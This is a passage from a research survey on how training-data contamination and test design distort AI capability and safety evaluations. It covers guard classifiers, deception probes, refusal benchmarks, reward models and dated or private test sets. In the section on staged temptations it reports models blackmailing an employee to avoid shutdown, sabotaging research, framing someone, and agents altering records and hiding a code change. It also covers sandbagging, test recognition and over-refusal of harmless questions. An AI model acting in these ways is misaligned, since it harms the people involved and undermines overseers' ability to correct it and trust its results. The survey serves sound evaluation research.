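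Direct contamination happens with guard models. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier whose training data included 899 of the 900 prompts in one benchmark's test set and 765 of the 900 in an adversarial version. The developers dropped that benchmark from their evaluation. They note that their exact-match check would miss near-duplicates within a source. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found data leakage in 57% of the papers on language-model security that it reviewed. In an experiment with classifiers that detect vulnerable code, adding a fifth of the test set to the training data raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11.

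A developer who has the training data can measure how similar the test data is to it, as *StepGuard* (2026) did for a guard model that monitors the individual steps of AI agents. In every benchmark, at least 99.7% of the test instructions had a cosine similarity below 0.90 to the nearest training instruction. The agents' tools overlapped more between the training and test data, but filtering out that overlap did not systematically lower the scores. The filtering result is the stronger evidence because semantic duplicates can have similarities well below 0.90.

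### Cases with a small gap

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a classifier that detects attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. The researchers held out each of four families of attack in turn, and the classifier caught an average of 99.98% of the held-out attacks with no false alarms. However, the task is narrow, and the families may resemble each other closely. The harmless prompts also came from a random split, so a classifier that had only learned to recognize their source, and flagged everything else, could have got the same result. Holding out a source of harmless prompts as well would rule this out.

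Deception probes, which read a model's activations to judge whether its response is deceptive, have the same problem to varying degrees. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested a probe on three datasets that were not in its training data, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. For comparison, it also trained probes on each of these datasets and scored them by random cross-validation.

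| Test dataset | AUC, probe trained elsewhere | AUC, cross-validation within the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, confirming | 0.874 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, reporting | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The activations contain enough information to detect deception in all three datasets, but a probe trained on other data can use most of that information in only one.

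The most recent LODO results for attack probes are better than Fomin's first ones. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) used 13 datasets and three open models, and scored each held-out dataset's attacks against a shared pool of harmless prompts. The probes scored almost perfectly on several held-out datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the AUC was 0.98 for AdvBench and 0.97 for SafeGuard. However, the remaining gap between random-split and held-out scores is unknown without random-split scores for the same probes.

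They also improved the scores by adding a short instruction after the user's message to classify the input as malicious or benign, and reading the activations at the end of that instruction. This raised Llama's average AUC from 0.898 to 0.936. An instruction to classify the input as "A" or "B", with no explanation of the letters, raised it to 0.934. Asking for a classification seems to make the activations easier to separate, whatever the categories are called. The gains were similar on Gemma-4-12B but small on Qwen3.5-9B, which already scored well.

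Despite its AUC of 0.936, the improved probe on Llama caught only about 51% of attacks on average at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, up from 31% without the instruction. On three of the nine datasets with attacks, it caught fewer than a third. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a probe with these average rates raises about 20 false alarms for every attack it catches.

### Attackers and traffic outside the datasets

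LODO estimates how a classifier would do on another dataset much like those in the pool. The right estimate depends on how the classifier will be used. For a filter that only has to stop people from reusing published attacks, the random split may give a more accurate estimate. For a public product, even LODO can be too optimistic, because it tests a fixed set of prompts that nobody wrote to defeat this particular classifier, while real attackers can see which prompts get through and change the others. A classifier could have no LODO gap and still fail against such an attacker. Fomin cites work by Nasr and colleagues (2025), who got past twelve recent defences by adapting their attacks.

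A real product's traffic may also resemble none of the datasets. David and Fomin tested only chat-style prompts and describe any extension to long conversations or records of an agent's tool use as conjecture. Five collections supplied most of the harmless prompts in Fomin's first pool, and messages from a hospital or law firm may be unlike all of them. Scores on held-out datasets could overstate or understate a classifier's performance on unfamiliar traffic, which may be harder or easier to classify.

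Even when a dataset is held out, similar data may remain in training. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless prompts. When LODO holds out one copy, the other stays in the training data, so removing the duplicates would probably widen the gap. The underlying language model may also have already been trained on the same public datasets, and the evaluator controls only the probe's training data.

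## Safety tests of a model's own behaviour

Developers also need to know how a model acts when no screening classifier intervenes. They send it harmful requests and count the refusals, or they set up situations in which misbehaviour would serve its goals. Because they also train models to behave well in these cases, a good result may reflect how closely the training resembled the test.

### The direction of the error

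Contamination of a capability benchmark makes a model look more capable than it is. In safety testing, it can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is, depending on the type of test.

| Test | What similar training data teaches | How the model then looks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Refusing these requests | Safer than it is |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | Answering these requests | Better at telling the two apart than it is |
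| Staged temptations | Behaving well in this kind of story | Safer than it is |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge useful for making weapons | The answers | More dangerous than it is |

Developers may release a model with too few safeguards if they overestimate its safety, or add unnecessary ones if they overestimate its dangerous capabilities. The last row is an inference from other capability tests, because the contamination experiments described earlier did not cover dangerous capabilities.

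Whether test prompts in the training data raise or lower a model's safety score also depends on the responses that accompany them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reports that WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, shares eight-word sequences with safety evaluations. A model trained on such conversations learns to refuse harmful requests if the chatbot refused them, but learns to comply if the chatbot complied, which may lower its safety score.

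### Repetition in AdvBench

AdvBench, the standard public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. According to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced it, the researchers wrote 50 harmful requests themselves and had a language model write more. For each batch, they showed the model five of their own requests and asked for ten new ones. The model kept producing the same requests, probably because the examples did not include its earlier output.

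Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 prompts in AdvBench that ask for bomb-making instructions, about 5% of the set. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured the similarity of every pair of prompts and found that over 45% of the prompts had a near-identical partner, with a similarity of at least 0.95. By that standard, AdvBench contains at most about 400 distinct requests, and fewer if the duplicates come in groups larger than two.

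At a looser similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of GSM8K questions. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because AdvBench prompts are short commands, many with the same opening words, while GSM8K questions are little stories. Two different AdvBench requests can therefore easily get a high similarity score. HarmBench had much less repetition than AdvBench. At the same threshold, 16% of its prompts were duplicates, compared with 3.5% of an equally large GSM8K sample.

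Researchers still use AdvBench as if its prompts were all different. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes it as "520 distinct harmful behaviors".

### How repetition changes a refusal rate

Suppose two models are identical except that one refuses to explain how to make a bomb and the other does not. Their AdvBench scores would differ by 4.6 percentage points, because 24 of the prompts ask how to make a bomb. If that request counted only once, the difference would be 0.2 points.

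Heavier repetition can reverse a ranking of models. A set of 520 prompts might contain 280 requests that appear once and 40 that appear in six versions each. That makes 320 distinct requests, and 46% of the prompts have a near-duplicate. In this simplified example, each model refuses either all versions of a request or none.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated requests refused | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
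| Other requests refused | 224 of 280 | 252 of 280 |
| Refusal rate, counting every prompt | 89.2% | 83.1% |
| Refusal rate, counting every request once | 82.5% | 88.1% |

Model A looks safer than model B if every prompt counts equally, but less safe if every distinct request does. Golchin and Wetter argue that duplicates can inflate safety scores, but this happens only when a model refuses the repeated requests more often than the others, as model A does. This pattern is plausible because people who write safety training data will probably think of the same requests that many test writers do.

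Repetition also makes a perfect result weaker evidence of safety. If a model refuses all 520 requests in a test and the requests are independent, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.6%. If only 320 of them are distinct, the limit is about 0.9%. The clustered standard error does not capture this added uncertainty, because it is zero when every response is a refusal.

### Rebuilt and balanced sets

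Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT to replace sets like AdvBench. It has 313 distinct prompts, with at least 50 in each of six categories of harm. About 70% of the prompts are new and 10% come from AdvBench. The set is intended to measure how well jailbreaks work. It cannot measure how often the latest models from the major developers refuse plain requests, because Souly and colleagues kept only prompts that those models refused.

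They also changed the scoring. Many earlier studies counted a jailbreak as successful whenever the model did not refuse. In StrongREJECT, a response gets

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1, and a language model rates how specific and convincing the response is on scales from 0 to 1. The score therefore depends on both willingness and ability. Refusal training on similar prompts would lower it, while near-duplicates of the requested information in the training data could raise it.

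In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) addressed a different kind of repetition, in which some subjects appear more often than others. They sorted the prompts of ten earlier datasets into 44 categories and found about three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm. Their own dataset has ten prompts per category, or 440 in total. Only 26 of these are identical to earlier prompts, though that count excludes reworded versions of earlier prompts.

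Counting every category equally is not neutral either. Most models answer requests for legal advice, one of the 44 categories, which alone lowers their scores by up to 2.3 points. A company that wants its model to give legal advice should leave the category out. Xie and colleagues designed the narrow categories partly so that users could make such choices.

A balanced set can still give a misleading result if models have been trained on similar prompts. *SSP-Bench* (2026) generates new prompts and compares models' results on them with their results on older, fixed tests. The correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.68 for the refusal tests reported individually, and was 0.73 for the average of the refusal tests. Some older tests evidently predict poorly how models compare on new requests, and averaging several helps. But a low correlation does not show that the old scores were too high, because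 it would also be low if nearly all models refused everything on the old test, or if the two tests covered different harms.

The same work shows why refusal rates on harmful prompts should be reported alongside refusal rates on harmless ones. Models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98–99% for safety but answered only 78–84% of the harmless borderline questions. Training that teaches a model to refuse anything resembling a test prompt would produce this pattern, but so would general caution.

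### Training near the test and far from it

A refusal test usually needs only one message and one response, but Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* tests models as agents in staged situations that leave them no harmless way to reach their goals. In one, a model with access to a company's email learns that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The test is whether the model blackmails him.

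Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared training data that resembled such tests to different degrees. They gave further training to Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model that predates the publication of the scenarios, so its pretraining data could not have included them. They then measured its average rate of misbehaviour across three situations: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

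For the near data, the researchers generated thousands of new situations with the same structure as the tests, in which a model has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They kept only the responses in which the model resisted the temptation. In an improved version, they generated the responses with added instructions that made the model reason about its values, then removed those instructions before training.

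In the distant data, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The user might be able to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight. A model drafted each response, then rewrote it to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave.

| Training data added | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Near, responses that resist temptation (30 million tokens) | 15% |
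| Near, with better reasoning (about 29 million tokens) | About 3% |
| Near, with better reasoning (about 85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Distant, without the final rewriting | 19% |
| Distant, with the final rewriting (3 million tokens) | About 1% |

On these tests, the quality of the training responses mattered more than how closely the training situations resembled the test. Training on thousands of examples of good behaviour in very similar situations removed only a third of the misbehaviour, while training on a much smaller set of well-reasoned advice removed nearly all of it.

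Training on the near data did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated assessment, where the model trained on advice had the best overall result. A developer who looked only at the three staged situations would have considered the two models equally safe. Kutasov and colleagues call training on near data risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

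They report a similar pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on the near data, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from that data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on the near data. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models also differ in size and in much of their other training.

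The original failures may also have occurred because the test situations differed from the training data. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its training against harmful behaviour used ordinary chats, without tools such as email. Kutasov and colleagues believe that this training did not carry over to agents. To test this, they added tool descriptions to some of the chat exercises and made the instructions more varied, although the model never needed the tools. Behaviour in the staged situations then improved somewhat faster during training. Sonnet 4 also sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude.

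Training on text even less similar to the tests also helped. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The training text contained no demonstrations of how to respond in the tests, so the improvement must have come from something more general than copying a response.

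The evidence is much thinner than for capability scores. It comes mainly from one company's experiments on its own models, with training data that outsiders cannot search. Kutasov and colleagues describe the distance between training and test situations but do not measure it, and their near and distant datasets also differ in size and content. They also do not split one set of situations into seen and unseen halves, which Spiesberger and colleagues did with benchmarks. So it is unclear how much of the good result on near tests comes from learning particular stories and how much from learning about this type of story.

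After Anthropic reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests, a more recent post on its Alignment Science blog described concerning behaviour in new staged situations. Agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf. Good results on the old tests therefore did not rule out other failures. The researchers searched widely for these cases, so they cannot be used to estimate how common such failures are.

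### Reward models and overlapping prompts

Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to train a language model to give answers people prefer. The reward model scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model scores a helpful answer to a harmful request higher than a refusal, training can make the language model less safe.

*RewardBench* (2024) tests whether reward models score the better of two answers to a prompt above the worse one. The benchmark took its prompts from existing tests, and its makers warned that some models might have trained on two of those tests.

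In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on about 80,000 pairs of answers, and the larger model led the RewardBench ranking. The benchmark's team then told them that about 5,000 training prompts might overlap with the test. A language model, Llama 3.1 405B, had generated the data containing these prompts, and the benchmark's team suspected that this model had been trained on the test prompts.

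A search for shared sequences of seven or more words flagged 5,402 training prompts and 673 test prompts. Liu and colleagues removed most of the flagged training data and retrained the models. Scores rose slightly, from 92.5% to 93.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 93.8% to 94.3% for the 27-billion-parameter model. Removing all the flagged data gave almost the same results.

The overlap was in the prompts, so the training data did not necessarily contain the right preferences. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs favoured different answers from RewardBench's. The increases are also small enough to be ordinary variation between training runs. The experiment gives no sign that these matches inflated the score, but the search could not detect semantic duplicates.

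*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased messages from real users. Models scored about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the original. The table shows the results for the larger Skywork model.

| Training data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Safety part of RewardBench | Safety part of RewardBench 2 |
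|---|---|---|---|---|
| With overlapping prompts | 93.8% | 75.8% | 92.0% | 94.2% |
| With most of them removed | 94.3% | 75.3% | 93.0% | 96.9% |

Removing the overlap increased the fall from 18 to 19 points. If overlap had caused the fall, removing it should have made the fall smaller. Both versions also did slightly better on the new safety questions than on the old ones, but the new questions are a weak test of unfamiliar prompts because they draw on an existing dataset.

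Part of the fall comes from the format. Most questions in RewardBench 2 have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%. Suppose a reward model prefers the right answer to any single wrong answer with probability q. In the Bradley–Terry model, the standard basis for training reward models, extending the choice to three equally tempting wrong answers gives

P(right answer ranks first) = q/[q + 3(1 − q)].

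For q = 0.938, this is 83%, so the new format could account for about 10 of the 18 points. Harder subjects explain much of the rest. The model scored 40.3% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter, and 70.5% on mathematics.

### Rival explanations for a fall

A model may behave worse on an unfamiliar safety test simply because the test is harder. Anthropic added more difficult tests of safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6, so a lower score on those would not by itself mean that earlier scores were inflated. But difficulty does not seem to explain every drop. *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) reports that changing the form of inputs while keeping their meaning made safety failures much more common in larger open models but changed usefulness scores by at most four points.

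A new scoring rule can also change the result. Souly and colleagues had people rate 1,361 responses to jailbreak attempts on a scale from 0 to 1. A program that only looked for refusal phrases overestimated the success of the attempts by 0.48 on average, compared with 0.01 for their own rule. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) finds that two language models used as judges agree closely on whether a model refused a harmless request, but disagree mainly about mixed responses, such as indirect help or an answer that begins with a warning. A model that gives many such responses could therefore seem to become safer or less safe when only the judge has changed.

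Comparing differently trained versions of one model on the same test avoids both problems. Kutasov and colleagues tested every version in the same situations and scored them all the same way, so neither the situations nor the scoring can explain why the model trained on advice did better in the broad assessment than the models trained on near data.

Even with this design, a model might behave well because it recognizes a test. Thousands of staged temptations could teach a model what such tests look like as well as how to behave in them. It might then do well on similar tests and worse in situations that seem real. Staging can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude read the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like the AIs in science fiction, which it might not do in an ordinary office.

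In one system card, Anthropic describes behavioural tests in which it inhibited a model's internal representations of being evaluated, to try to separate good behaviour from test recognition. Using this method on models with near and distant training could help to show whether near training had taught better conduct or only better recognition of tests. If suppressing recognition made the near-trained model misbehave in the blackmail scenario, but not the model trained on advice, recognition would be the likelier explanation for the near-trained model's good score.

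## New test questions: later dates, private sets and regenerated items

Anthropic could compare differently trained versions of Claude because it does the training. An outside evaluator cannot hold out a block of data or clear a buffer around a test question, because either would require training the model again. The evaluator can instead find or write questions that did not exist when the developer collected the training data.

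### Questions from after the training cutoff

A model whose training data end in December cannot have trained on a question written the following February. Kutasov and colleagues relied on this when they chose Claude Sonnet 4, which predates the published blackmail scenario. *LiveCodeBench*, which Jain, Han and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the same principle to programming contests by recording when each problem appeared. One DeepSeek model scored much lower on problems from LeetCode, a practice site for programmers, that appeared after the model's release than on earlier ones. There was little sign of such a drop on other contest sites.

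A drop of this kind can have two causes. Suppose that a model would score a₁ on the old questions and a₂ on the new ones without any help from related training data, and that such data add g₁ and g₂. The drop is then

(a₁ + g₁) − (a₂ + g₂) = (a₁ − a₂) + (g₁ − g₂).

The evaluator wants to know g₁, the inflation of the old score. The drop in score equals g₁ only if the training data don't help the model answer the new questions and those questions are exactly as hard as the old ones.

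Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, test models on mathematics competitions within hours or days of the event. They also compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 papers of two American contests, AIME and HMMT, using human contestants' scores to adjust for differences in difficulty. If contestants at a certain rank scored 50% in 2025 and 60% in 2024, a model that scored 50% in 2025 should also have scored about 60% in 2024. On AIME, many models scored 10 to 20 points higher than expected in 2024, and QwQ-Preview-32B, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, scored about 40 points higher. The discrepancy was much smaller on HMMT, probably because that contest is less prominent and fewer copies of it reach the training data.

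AIME has only 30 questions a year. For a model with 60% accuracy, the difference between its scores in two years has a standard error of up to about 13 points, so a gap of 10 to 20 points in one model could be chance. Many models show the gap, but this adds less evidence than if they had answered different questions. They all answered the same 60, and the 2024 questions may have suited computers better than students. But a difference between the two years' questions cannot explain why QwQ-Preview-32B was so far above the other models, so the evidence of contamination is strongest for that model.

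### New software tasks

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) collects dated tasks from public code repositories. Each task consists of a reported problem and the change that resolved it. The model receives the report and the code and must write its own change. A program then runs tests that failed before the official change and passed after it. The leaderboard flags a result if any of its tasks predates the model's release. The release date is a stricter threshold than the training cutoff, which developers may state only roughly and which may not cover data added in post-training.

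The table shows the share of tasks that five of the models resolved in two periods.

| Model | January 2025 | March–April 2025 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 31.1% | 26.7% | −4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 21.7% | 21.3% | −0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 19.1% | 21.9% | +2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 8.2% | 11.2% | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) | 8.2% | 9.3% | +1.1 |

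The last three models came out before either period, so they serve as a control for difficulty. Their scores rose, which suggests that the later tasks were no harder. Across all 13 models and settings, nine scores rose and the average change was +0.5 points.

Only GPT-4.1 shows a noticeable drop, and there are good reasons to doubt that contamination caused it. OpenAI put the model's knowledge cutoff at June 2024, before both periods. The published standard errors, about 1 point, cover only the variation between five runs on the same tasks. The reported percentages imply about 117 tasks in the first period and 105 in the second. When the choice of tasks is also taken into account, the difference between the periods has a standard error of roughly 5 points.

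Badertdinov and colleagues found much larger gaps when they compared the new tasks with SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of the same type. All seven open models they compared did worse on the new tasks, with the March version of DeepSeek-V3 falling from 39.7% to 21.3%. A serious alternative explanation is that the new tasks may be harder. People had checked the SWE-bench Verified tasks for clear descriptions and fair tests, while the new tasks were collected automatically, and some may be impossible to solve from their descriptions. The researchers trained a classifier to recognize unclear descriptions, but it was right 79% of the time, slightly less than the 80% they would have achieved by giving every task the more common label.

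The two versions of DeepSeek-V3 offer a better comparison, because the difference in quality between the public and new tasks is the same for both. Between December and March, the model gained 4.5 points on the public benchmark and lost 0.6 on the new tasks. This fits with the newer version having trained on more material resembling the public benchmark, though the scores on the new tasks are noisy enough that a real gain of two or three points could go undetected.

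### When there is no drop

Recent models' scores seldom drop suddenly on later problems. *InteractBench* (2026), a benchmark of competitive programming problems with some information initially hidden, tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. For each year, it plots the average score on all problems released from that year onward. These averages change gradually.

However, averaging each year's score with those of all later years can obscure a sudden drop. Suppose a model scores 70% on problems from each of the first four years and 60% on those from the fifth, with the same number of problems per year. The plotted values are 68%, 67.5%, 66.7%, 65% and 60%, so the sudden 10-point drop looks like a gradual decline that steepens. Plotting each year separately would show the drop clearly, but with larger error bars.

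Contamination can also occur without a drop in scores after the training cutoff. *Test of Time* (2025) finds that the pattern over time depends heavily on how the evaluator writes the questions, even when the source material is the same. When a language model wrote questions from papers that were demonstrably in the training data, scores did not fall after the cutoff.

In the formula, the drop can be zero however large the inflation is, as long as g₁ and g₂ are equal. This happened with MuSR, where training on exact copies of half the mysteries raised Olmo 3's scores on both halves by more than 21 points. An evaluator who had treated the halves as old and new questions would have found almost no drop.

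New competition papers are in a similar position, because each resembles its predecessors in format and subject, and developers can train on decades of past papers. Some new questions are also near-duplicates of existing ones. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found similar versions of 8 of the 30 questions in AIME 2025 and 1 of the 30 in HMMT 2025. If a model would otherwise have solved 60% of those 8 AIME questions, seeing the similar versions could raise its AIME score by at most 10.7 points. Most of the 8 were easy, though, and a model that would otherwise have solved 90% of them could gain at most 2.7 points.

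A dated test also stays new only briefly. GPT-5 scored 95.0% on AIME 2025, but OpenAI released the model six months after the contest. Evaluators therefore need a steady supply of new contests that are hard enough for current models. If a model answers nearly everything on both the old and the new test, evaluators can learn little about inflation by comparing its scores. Balunovic and colleagues expected contests with a single final answer to become too easy as early as 2026. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper on the same platform, reports that only one of the original tests was still actively maintained by May 2026. The additions include the 2026 editions of AIME and HMMT and 103 research-level questions from January to April.

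Each contest also has few questions, which makes scores less precise. Balunovic and colleagues report an average of 91.3% for GPT-5 over 130 questions, with a margin of 2.4 points. They calculated the margin by treating the four attempts at each question as independent. If the four attempts at each question always succeeded or failed together, the correct margin would be about 4.9 points.

### Private copies of a public test

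An evaluator can also write a second version of a public test and keep it secret, rather than wait for new contests. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their set, GSM1k, contains 1,205 new word problems that people wrote without help from language models. They matched it to GSM8K on features such as the number of reasoning steps and how often people solved the problems.

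Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and scores dropped consistently across the Phi and Mistral families. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorization was part of the cause. Scores for the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google dropped little or not at all, and even the models with the largest drops could solve many of the new problems. For a model with 70% accuracy, chance alone can produce a difference of about 3.6 points between sets of these sizes, so the method cannot detect small inflation.

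Closer matching also makes it harder to detect gains that extend to a whole type of problem. A perfectly matched set contains the same kinds of problems in the same proportions, so these gains, such as those on MuSR, raise the scores on both sets equally. In the forest example, this amounts to measuring another plot in a district that already has training plots. GSM1k was therefore good evidence that the leading models of 2024 had not merely memorized GSM8K's questions, but it could not show how much practice on school arithmetic had helped them, or whether that practice would help with anything else.

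Most later private tests were designed to be more difficult, which makes the comparison harder to repeat. FrontierMath, a largely private set of very hard mathematics problems, was not written to match an older public test, so there is no public score to compare with its results. Young's new prompts for guard models are closer to GSM1k in design, but Young did not match them to the public ones.

Balunovic and colleagues raise practical objections to private sets. Outsiders cannot check the questions or reproduce the scores, and the owners may give only some companies access. Good questions are also expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, needed a $500,000 prize pool. The questions are also hard to keep secret, because testing a closed model usually means sending them to its developer's servers.

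### New names, numbers and conditions

Generating new versions of old questions costs much less than writing new ones. The best-known example is Mirzadeh and colleagues' templates for GSM8K. Most of the models they tested scored lower on average on the new versions than on the original questions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Adding a statement that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer cut accuracy by as much as 65%.

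A drop in a model's score when only the names in a question are changed is a fairly direct sign that the model remembers the wording. In an extreme case, small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on many copies of the MATH test failed almost every reworded problem. A drop after the numbers are changed is less clear evidence, since larger numbers also make the arithmetic harder.

A regenerated question is still a near-duplicate of the original because it has the same solution, so a model that learned the solution from a leaked copy can use it again. Balunovic and colleagues make this objection to the whole approach. Regenerating a question is like moving an ecological test plot by a few metres, which defeats a model that looks up exact coordinates but hardly affects one that uses the neighbouring plot.

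Changing a condition can alter a question enough that the original method no longer works. For example, the smallest value of x + 9/x for positive x is 6, at x = 3, which a standard shortcut finds. If x has to be at least 4, the shortcut still gives 6, but the right answer is 6.25. Huang, Guo and colleagues made changes of this sort to 279 of the hardest problems in MATH for *MATH-Perturb* (2025). On the versions that needed a different method, o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored about 16 points lower than on the originals. The researchers noticed that models sometimes applied a familiar method without checking whether it still fitted. The new versions may also be harder, so even a model that had never seen the originals would probably score somewhat lower on them.

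### Right on every version

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses variants to measure consistency. The benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions. In one question, the model must count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

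The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also repeated the questions and counted the families in which a model answered every version correctly every time. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

A model has to answer all four versions of a question correctly on all four attempts, so the lower figure does not mean that the models were less accurate on the variants. A model that was right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 answers right for only 61% of the families. The actual figure is much higher because the errors cluster. Families with any errors have, on average, between three and four wrong answers out of 16, so the models can usually solve these questions too, but not reliably.

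Kelly and colleagues wrote new starting questions that had not appeared elsewhere, so the models had no original to remember, yet the models' answers still varied between versions. A spread of scores across versions, like the 12-point gap between one model's best and worst scores on Mirzadeh and colleagues' tests, is therefore weak evidence of memorization. An evaluator who suspects memorization should check whether the model scores higher on the published version than on the others, and whether this advantage is missing when the starting question was never published.

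Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models tend to fail, so the 85.8% also does not estimate how reliable the models are on simple tasks in general. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts, and they wanted failures that would look absurd to people. Such questions are useful for finding weaknesses. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, so a company that uses a model only for text could expect a different result.

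### Problems that nobody had solved

Open research problems have no published solutions to copy, and for many of them a computer can check a proposed answer without an answer key. Until recently, such problems were too hard to be useful as test items. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an internal model on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports complete solutions for 63% of the problems and solutions of special cases for another 27%.

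One of these results concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, whereas earlier mathematicians had ruled out only a thin, narrowing region. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the full Riemann hypothesis in November, and that within a few months AIs or people with heavy help from AI had solved dozens of open problems. Leech and colleagues counted only 21% of OpenAI's October results as counterexamples, so the model did not succeed mainly by searching for exceptions.

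These results show that the models can do more than reproduce solutions from their training data. They do not show that the problems are very different from that data, since a new proof can combine known methods. Leech and colleagues note that the stated contribution of the paper on the zeta function is to make two existing methods compatible. A near-duplicate would have supplied the solution, but here the model had to find out which of many known techniques would work together.

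Evaluators also need to check that a problem really was open. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website that lists problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 of these problems changed from "open" to "solved", but some had been solved years earlier and the solutions had only just been found. A model that solves such a problem may have trained on the earlier solution.

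Open problems are much less informative about how often a model succeeds. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems in August 2026, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not reported how many others the model had failed to solve. The October release did include the number attempted. The model worked on about 4,000 problems, obtained a result on 9% of them and completely solved about 6%. An earlier announcement gave a rate of 45%, but for a different list of problems and a different amount of computation. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result in October took roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, while the earlier effort, according to Leech and colleagues, used swarms of 10,000 agents.

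A count of solved problems, such as the dozens that djbinder mentions, does not give a success rate because it leaves out failed attempts. It also combines problems that AIs solved alone with problems that people solved with AI help. Famous open problems are a small and unusual part of mathematics.

A fixed list of open problems makes it possible to calculate a model's success rate. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems, each with a program that checks proposed solutions. One is to find a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. If every model gets the same list and the same budget, the failures count as well as the successes. The rate still applies only to problems whose solutions a program can check, which excludes most requests for an explanation or a theory.

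### Drawing new questions from the intended use

New questions prevent copying, but a score also depends on which questions the evaluator includes. As with the map of the Amazon, the average is an unbiased estimate only if the evaluator draws the cases from the intended use with known probabilities, and none of these tests was built that way.

The tasks in SWE-rebench are real and recent, but they are far from a random sample. Badertdinov and colleagues started with about 450,000 changes to public code. They kept only changes that came from mostly-Python projects with permissive licences, included tests and affected no more than 15 files. Their program then had to install the software automatically, which worked for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. Fewer than 5% of the original changes ended up in the dataset. A model's score on this dataset may be a poor guide to its performance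 on an old Java system with no tests.

Suppose a software company wants to know what share of its support tickets a model can resolve. Routine changes that resemble public code make up 40% of the tickets, and the model resolves 80% of these. The rest involve the company's own unusual code, and the model resolves 30% of them. Overall, it resolves 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50% of the tickets. A benchmark of familiar tasks would overestimate this rate at 80%, and one that excluded anything resembling public code would underestimate it at 30%.

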